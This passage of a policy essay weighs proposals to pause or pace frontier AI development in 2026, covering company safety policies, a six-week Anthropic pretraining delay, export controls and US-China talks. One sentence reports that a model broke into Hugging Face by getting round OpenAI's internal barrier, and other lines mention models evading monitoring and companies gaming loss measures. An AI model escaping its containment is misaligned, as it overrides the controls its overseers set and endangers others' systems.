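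Kaplan also thinks such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz agrees, and writes in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning reliably makes alignment worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case the limit would come too late to prevent what its supporters fear most.

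Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game, because a company can make its loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. An auditor would spot that, but a company could more subtly train a model to give 1% of tokens a one-in-a-million chance when it would otherwise have given them 50%. This would raise its loss by 0.13, enough to hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace. To catch this, auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities.

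Some of the other problems look easier to fix. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 with a figure from Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test. Kaplan considers loss a far better measure of capability than training compute. He would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research, and he raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity limit as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add to it once they had a common standard.

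### The jump when a pause ends

A pause on training doesn't necessarily stop people from making chips or developing better algorithms. When it ends, companies can use all the chips and algorithms they have saved up at once, a store researchers call an overhang. The table shows how much stronger the first training run after a two-year pause could be, if chips would otherwise double every year and algorithms would improve threefold.

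| What continues during the pause | Increase in effective training compute when it ends |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| Chip production | 4 times |
| Research on algorithms | 9 times |
| Both | 36 times |

Critics of pauses fear that people would then have only a few months to absorb changes that would otherwise have been spread over two years. Safety researchers would have fewer intermediate models to learn from, which strengthens Belrose's objection to pausing. A company or state that broke the pause could also use its stored ideas while the others were still waiting, much as the Soviet Union did when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Someone might also steal the stored ideas during the pause and use them elsewhere.

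Nearly every kind of slowdown leaves companies with something they can use to advance quickly when it ends. Larsen and colleagues note that a cap on research leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves a finished model that it can suddenly put to work. A perplexity limit leaves unused ideas for pretraining, but the overall jump would be somewhat smaller because companies can keep improving models in later stages of training.

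They reply that a jump makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. Even with a 36-fold jump, AI in this example would be no further ahead at the end of two years than without the pause, and people would have had two more years to study the models they already had. Whether the pause would be worthwhile depends on how much people learned in those years and on whether safety research needs newer models to make progress.

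Regulators could also lift the limit in steps. If they let effective compute triple every three months, the 36-fold increase would take about ten months instead of arriving in one training run, and they could stop again if a new model behaved badly. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms during the pause so that less progress accumulates. That would make the jump smaller but bring back the problem of checking what researchers and their AI agents are working on.

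## What AI companies have done when asked to hold back

Since 2023, AI companies have had several chances to slow down when no law required it. The best evidence of how willing they are is what they trained, released and postponed, and whether they kept their promises once doing so became expensive.

### After the 2023 letter

No leading laboratory announced a pause in response to the March 2023 letter. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done much of what the letter asked for, but for its own reasons and without the public, verifiable commitment the signers wanted.

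Google carried on, announcing in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini. In December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic was raising money in spring 2023 for a model ten times as capable as the best then available. In a pitch to investors obtained by the news site TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to pause for six months.

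In May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no request to stop anything, and none of their companies announced plans to do so.

Elon Musk, the best-known signer of the March letter, was meanwhile starting a competitor. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced the company publicly in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 specialised chips. Musk said when he launched the company that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. That is consistent with starting xAI, since someone can want everybody to stop and still prefer to compete if others continue. But he registered the company before anyone could have known how the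 laboratories would respond to the letter, so their refusal can't have been his reason for starting it.

### Promises to stop if safeguards were missing

Several companies instead promised to stop later, if their models became dangerous before their safeguards were ready. Anthropic published the first detailed promise of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory safety levels for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger security and stricter testing, and Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet the requirements in time. It made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that threatened an imminent catastrophe.

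In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, adding that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to admit the danger publicly and press the American government to act. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a model that needed the next level of security, it narrowed the definition of that level to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.

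In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to stop training when safeguards weren't ready. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company would still delay development if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. In 2023 it had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but Washington had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements without government help.

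These reasons are serious, but Anthropic could have foreseen the competition in 2023. The promise was meant for the moment when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as that moment approached. Its problem resembles Professor Procrastinate's. A company that expects to give way under pressure may do better to make a smaller promise it will keep, though outsiders then have less reason to rely on its next promise.

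OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

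This is much like a stag hunt, in which each party holds back only if it expects the others to. But OpenAI's and Google's clauses only cover the case where a rival is careless, when they let the company relax its safeguards. Neither company promised to stop if its rivals did. Sixteen companies came closer to a common rule at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they undertook not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. However, each company set its own thresholds, and no inspector checked them.

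Through 2025, no leading developer announced that it had halted a training run under one of these policies. The policies did lead companies to add safeguards when doing so was practical. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Such safeguards are useful, but adding them is much easier than halting training.

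### The calls of September 2026

Pressure to slow down increased in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, the resignation drew public attention to the safety debate and provoked outrage in Congress.

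Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
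- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is "legally challenging". Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

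Anthropic committed only to embedding evaluators, the one step a company can complete alone. Amodei wrote in November that the evaluators had begun work, and a White House accord has encouraged similar steps elsewhere. Anthropic also invited the research group METR to examine its internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's access was more than symbolic, since it led to a finding that was unflattering to a company that had just called for a slowdown.

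Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, found the comparison misleading. He pointed out in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can tell the public that a company is accelerating but can't make it slow down.

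Altman quickly agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Hassabis backed the call too, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk and Amodei are business partners as well as competitors. Even the Washington Free Beacon's hostile editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) acknowledged that Amodei's counterparts at the other three companies had joined him.

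This agreement is useful evidence that some AI executives are willing to ask for restraint. It is much weaker evidence that any of them would accept it, since none offered in their replies to limit their own training runs. OpenAI had gone a little further in August, when it announced that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. The public could use GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so the slowdown didn't delay the release for long.

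### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay outlining possible legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, lists its five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. Every frontier company would have to give evaluators the access that Anthropic had granted voluntarily. The government could block a model's release or internal use if it posed an unacceptable danger to the public. To control the pace of frontier development, it could also block models that reached certain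 capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

That last power would work like the 2023 safety policies, except that a government would decide when safeguards were good enough. Lifland supports giving a government that power but expects constant disputes, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure such risks. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, as SB 27 would.

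The speed limit is the most specific proposal. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei called this "a control rod", after the devices that slow a nuclear reactor. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that runs without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI internally for years for ordinary tasks, such as writing code to filter data, and he considers this unremarkable.

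The trial wait that Anthropic set itself is 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Forecasters have estimated how much delay each measure would cause:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
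| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) is the source of the figures in the last column. It uses the same AI Futures Project model of how AI might accelerate its own development as Lifland did, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty around them. He gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, which the table splits between 60 and 90. He also assumes the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed.

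The delays are modest because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period would provide about four extra months. They find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting nearly six months after each new model.

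In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), the Swedish mathematician who attacked Bostrom's calculation, sharply criticizes the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. Häggström supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days.

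### What stopped at Anthropic, and what didn't

The November essay also disclosed that Anthropic had already postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights (its parameters). He said that no safety incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

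Anthropic continued much of its other work during the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points to a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research and development continued. He expected this to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Customers kept access to every existing Claude model, including the two released on 9 November.

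Anthropic did hold back in other ways. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. It also limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring from the teams that make models more capable. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

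Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both may be right, since Amodei is describing a loss of commercial position and Lifland is describing a delay in dangerous AI. If agents and researchers can make most of their progress without a new pretrained model, postponing one may hurt a company's position a good deal but delay dangerous AI very little. Lifland's estimate also excludes whatever the reassigned staff achieve, which could matter more than the six weeks.

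METR's finding also helps in estimating how much a six-week stop would slow a company down. Suppose Anthropic makes progress twice as fast as it did a year ago. Even if it had stopped everything for six weeks of the year, which it did not, it would still have made about 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year.

Even so, Anthropic did roughly what its first Responsible Scaling Policy had promised. It judged that its safeguards weren't good enough for the next model, and it waited. It had withdrawn the general promise nine months earlier, but it seemed to be ahead of its competitors, which was one of the two conditions for a delay that the February policy had kept. A company with a lead may be willing to give up some of it for safety. This is encouraging evidence about the leader, but much weaker evidence about a company in second or third place.

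Outsiders can't yet confirm how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might just have finished pretraining some models and be moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public announcement would be so flagrant that someone inside the company would expose it. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by publishing how the company used its chips between November and January.

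### Sacrifice, strategy or regulatory capture

People who accept the same facts about Anthropic disagree about its motives. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post, sees the delay and the staff moves as sacrifices by people who are worried about AI, and defends their refusal to stop altogether. He argues that if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

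The argument depends on how other companies would respond. Anthropic should stop unilaterally if it thinks this is more than about 57% likely to persuade every other company to slow down, assuming that such a slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. The argument also assumes, more questionably, that Anthropic is the safest developer. Leaders of a rival company could believe the same about themselves, and each company would then continue in order to protect the world from the others.

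Amodei considers staying near the front part of the safety strategy. He calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and the market pushes competitors to copy it. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. He thinks even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate, so the gains don't justify the faster race.

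Others see a company protecting its commercial position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he called for it to slow down. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was telling investors that its products could eventually serve a market worth $30 trillion a year. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. Its shares began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised a record $81 billion.

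Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. If investors had thought the delay would seriously harm the company's position in the race, one would expect the price to have fallen. But a single day's trading is poor evidence, particularly since rumours, which the company hadn't confirmed, had spread that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption. The rise does suggest that a leading company can briefly postpone a model without frightening its shareholders, though a year's delay would be much more likely to worry them.

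The most hostile interpretation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, often to keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used that term for Amodei's November plan, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya had made a similar charge in September, writing that Amodei wanted to stop open-source AI and concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Political Wire's blog post about the requests, *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026), suggested that the three companies might just want to block new competitors.

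Parts of the plan fit this charge. The leaders of a trillion-dollar industry can pay for audits, licensed testers and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. A waiting period fits the charge less well, because the company with the best model loses most when it can't use that model for research. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm caused by their negligence. A company that mainly wanted comfortable rules for itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

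Sacks has also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Coxon's later conduct makes that hard to believe. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

The companies' motives help predict what they will do when no one is monitoring them, but they matter less for judging a law, since a sincere executive can propose a rule that doesn't work.

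### Whether a company can slow down alone

Sacks made a stronger argument in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, summed it up as "You Don’t Need Washington’s Permission". A company plainly doesn't need approval to slow its own work, as Anthropic showed two months later when it postponed its training run without a law, a treaty or a promise from anyone else.

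The companies answer that a developer who slows down alone loses the lead to others, who may be less careful. That argument rules out a long pause, but not one shorter than the company's lead. Amodei himself argues that America has other ways to restrain China, such as chip export controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The companies' argument is stronger when the threat is an American rival only weeks behind, but a national law would restrain that rival too.

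Sacks's argument also leaves out agreements between companies. Each company can slow down development by itself, but they may need the government's help to slow down together legally. If he wants to show that the companies are bluffing, the administration could offer legal protection for a verified joint slowdown and see which companies sign.

Some critics have stopped waiting for the companies to act. In October 2026, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had already broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, and that some of them argued the company had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

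Departures could slow a company that depends on a few highly skilled people, and Coxon's departure had more effect on the public debate than many reports written by insiders. But the people most likely to answer Bengio's appeal are also the most likely to object to a dangerous training run or expose a fake pause. If they all left, the companies would still have their chips, their models and a growing number of AI agents to do the research.

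## What governments have done about calls for a pause

AI companies say they can't all slow down together without help from governments. The American and Chinese governments both dismissed the idea in September 2026, and by late November neither had proposed a pause of any kind. But three months before President Trump turned the companies down, his administration made one of them withdraw its two newest models within hours.

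### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then reported a possible way around the safeguards meant to stop people from using the models to find and exploit software flaws. An administration official told Axios that the government had pressed Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026).

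On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter under American export-control law. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, a person close to the company said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

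Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*.

Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed some trusted organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI released its next generation of models to only a small group of partners because the government had requested it, though not ordered it. OpenAI expected wider access within weeks. The Commerce Department ended the directive against Anthropic on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

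The legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Officials had apparently never treated a model itself as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 they had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give officials power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors doubted that officials already had it. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

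This episode is strong evidence that governments are not too slow, or too close to the industry, to restrain an AI company. Officials stopped a company worth about $900 billion from selling its best products with one letter and no vote in Congress. They could also see immediately whether it had obeyed, because anyone can check whether a model is on sale.

Stopping research would be harder. The directive kept Anthropic's foreign employees away from two models, which probably disrupted some projects, but it didn't forbid the company to train the next one. A training run by American staff on American chips exports nothing, so officials would probably need a different law to stop it. They would also need inspectors or informants to know whether it had stopped. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. The European Commission can tell a company to withdraw a risky general-purpose model from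 the European market, but the law mostly doesn't cover research until a model is for sale.

A ban on selling AI models can make matters worse if companies continue their research. They would still use their strongest models to build stronger ones, while outside researchers would lose the chance to find the models' faults.

The officials also had a narrower aim than a pause. They wanted to keep a hacking tool away from foreigners and took no position on whether AI was advancing too fast.

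### Trump's answer in September

When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September, Altman told Fortune that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety.

Trump rejected calls for a pause. On 13 September he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrails the country needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also telephoned Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, who was on stage and put him on speaker. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," Trump told the crowd, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). He called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage.

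None of these remarks addressed whether a pause could be verified. Trump says that the danger is exaggerated and that whoever wins the race will gain an enormous prize. In most models of a race, a leader who believes both things keeps going whatever the other side does. Better inspections therefore wouldn't change his mind, but evidence that AI was dangerous to the United States itself might. The June order shows that his administration will act against a model it considers dangerous, at least when the danger is hacking.

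### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers frontier AI as it exists now, not only the smarter-than-human systems that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit. The name reflects Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", a switch he ordered federal agencies to make in official documents the same day.

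The signers were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

| Layer | Task |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems |
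| An internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Check the controls independently |
| An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure that problems get fixed |

None of the four limits how fast a company may build stronger models, how much computing power it may use for research, or how soon it may use a new model to help build the next. They also don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

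The accord has no legal force either, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

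Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of the practices in place. OpenAI, for example, had an internal barrier meant to cut its models off from the web, and the model that broke into Hugging Face got round it. So the first layer adds little by itself. The outside auditor could matter more, because an auditor who can already watch a company train its models could also check whether it was keeping to a limit on research. The accord might therefore make a later slowdown easier to enforce, though it does nothing to bring one about.

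### Congress after the November elections

Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote and be able to summon executives and officials to hearings.

Trump can veto any bill on the pace of AI, and Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, including many from Republicans, to override him. On 19 November, he said of strong regulations to control the technology, "Frankly, I won't allow that." The election result doesn't show that Democrats agree on a pause, since voters had plenty of other reasons to punish the governing party.

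Supporters of a slowdown could try to attach limits to a spending bill that Trump needs to sign. They could also start by requiring something he has already accepted, such as the accord's outside audits. Until one of these works, the states have more room to act than Congress. California's legislature, for example, is considering SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which was introduced in December 2026.

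### What China's government objects to

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about it. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together.

In an editorial, the state-run newspaper Global Times more bluntly called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation had some basis, since Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China. In the same essay, he wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

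The timing was also poor, because days earlier three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

Many people in China also see the proposed slowdown as a way to protect an American lead. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, dismissed Amodei's essay as "self-serving editorializing" from a company whose advantage was shrinking. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said Xi regards AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power, and won't ask for American permission to speed up or slow down.

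But Guo was answering a question about an American executive's essay, and the American government had made no offer. His words are therefore weak evidence about what China would do if Washington proposed a joint pause with inspections of both sides.

There are some signs that Beijing might listen to calls for a pause. In September the head of the Ministry of State Security, Chen Yixin, described AI as a direct threat to the Communist Party's control and called for more government oversight of it. That concern gives the party a reason to avoid uncontrollable AI, whatever the Americans do. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA said that China's safety researchers hold sophisticated discussions about cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

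China also says it wants international rules. Xi has called for a global framework for governing AI, with a large role for developing countries. Vice-President Han Zheng told the United Nations in September that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good". In November another foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called AI a shared resource for humanity and opposed political divisions in governing it, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). These statements contain no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI.

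The Chinese approach would make a pause harder in one respect, because Chinese companies tend to release their models' weights for anyone to download and run. Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening because it ran only on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No government could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied, so any restraint would have to come before release.

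### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. On the morning of their first talks, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Trump overstated their agreement. Xi argued during the visit that AI must develop under human control, although he didn't ask for a slowdown.

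The United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments published nearly identical summaries, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call it the AI Dialogue. The first session had already taken place that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the next was due in November.

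On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in New York that he hoped the US and China would use their AI talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, described the talks so far as technical and "a work in progress", with nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

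Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, with trade, Iran and AI on the agenda. Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", a change from his September position, but added that "we didn't get into the definition", as BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

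Bessent described a firmer result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

| What they agreed in 2026 | What they left open |
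|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Whether it can discuss limits on development |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents (September) | Who staffs it, what counts as an incident, what happens after an alert |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November, as Trump tells it) | What they are |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November, as Bessent tells it) | How either side would check |

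It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met again in November. Two days before the summit, neither government had announced a date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and news reports of the summit don't mention a separate session between officials. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But that conversation lasted an hour and covered several other subjects, so it could hardly replace a meeting where specialists compare how they test models.

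The incident channel could matter to a future pause. Some advocates expect governments to act only after a frightening accident, and a shared account of what went wrong would help both governments draw the same conclusion. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without such an account, a government might mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. He also argued that the two countries lack a common standard for when to raise the alarm. Both governments would also be tempted to keep quiet, since reporting an accident reveals something about what their laboratories can do.

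### Who would gain from slowing down together

In Washington, the usual objection to a slowdown is that China would use it to catch up. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The objection in Beijing is that a slowdown would keep China behind. Either objection can be right, depending on what the rules of the slowdown are.

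The AI Futures Project estimates that a Chinese company working at its normal speed would need about a year to reach today's American level. On that estimate, if only the Americans stop, the company catches up in a year. If both countries halve their speed, or both stop completely for a year, it needs two years to reach that level, and the Americans will have advanced beyond it by then. The kind of speed limit Amodei wants would therefore tend to preserve the American lead, as his Chinese critics suspect.

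A ceiling on capability, unlike a speed limit, would erase the American lead over China. If both countries agreed not to go beyond today's American level, the Americans would have to stop at once, while the Chinese could continue for a year until they caught up. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November could have this effect. American officials who distrust a slowdown would have better grounds for objecting to a ceiling than to a speed limit.

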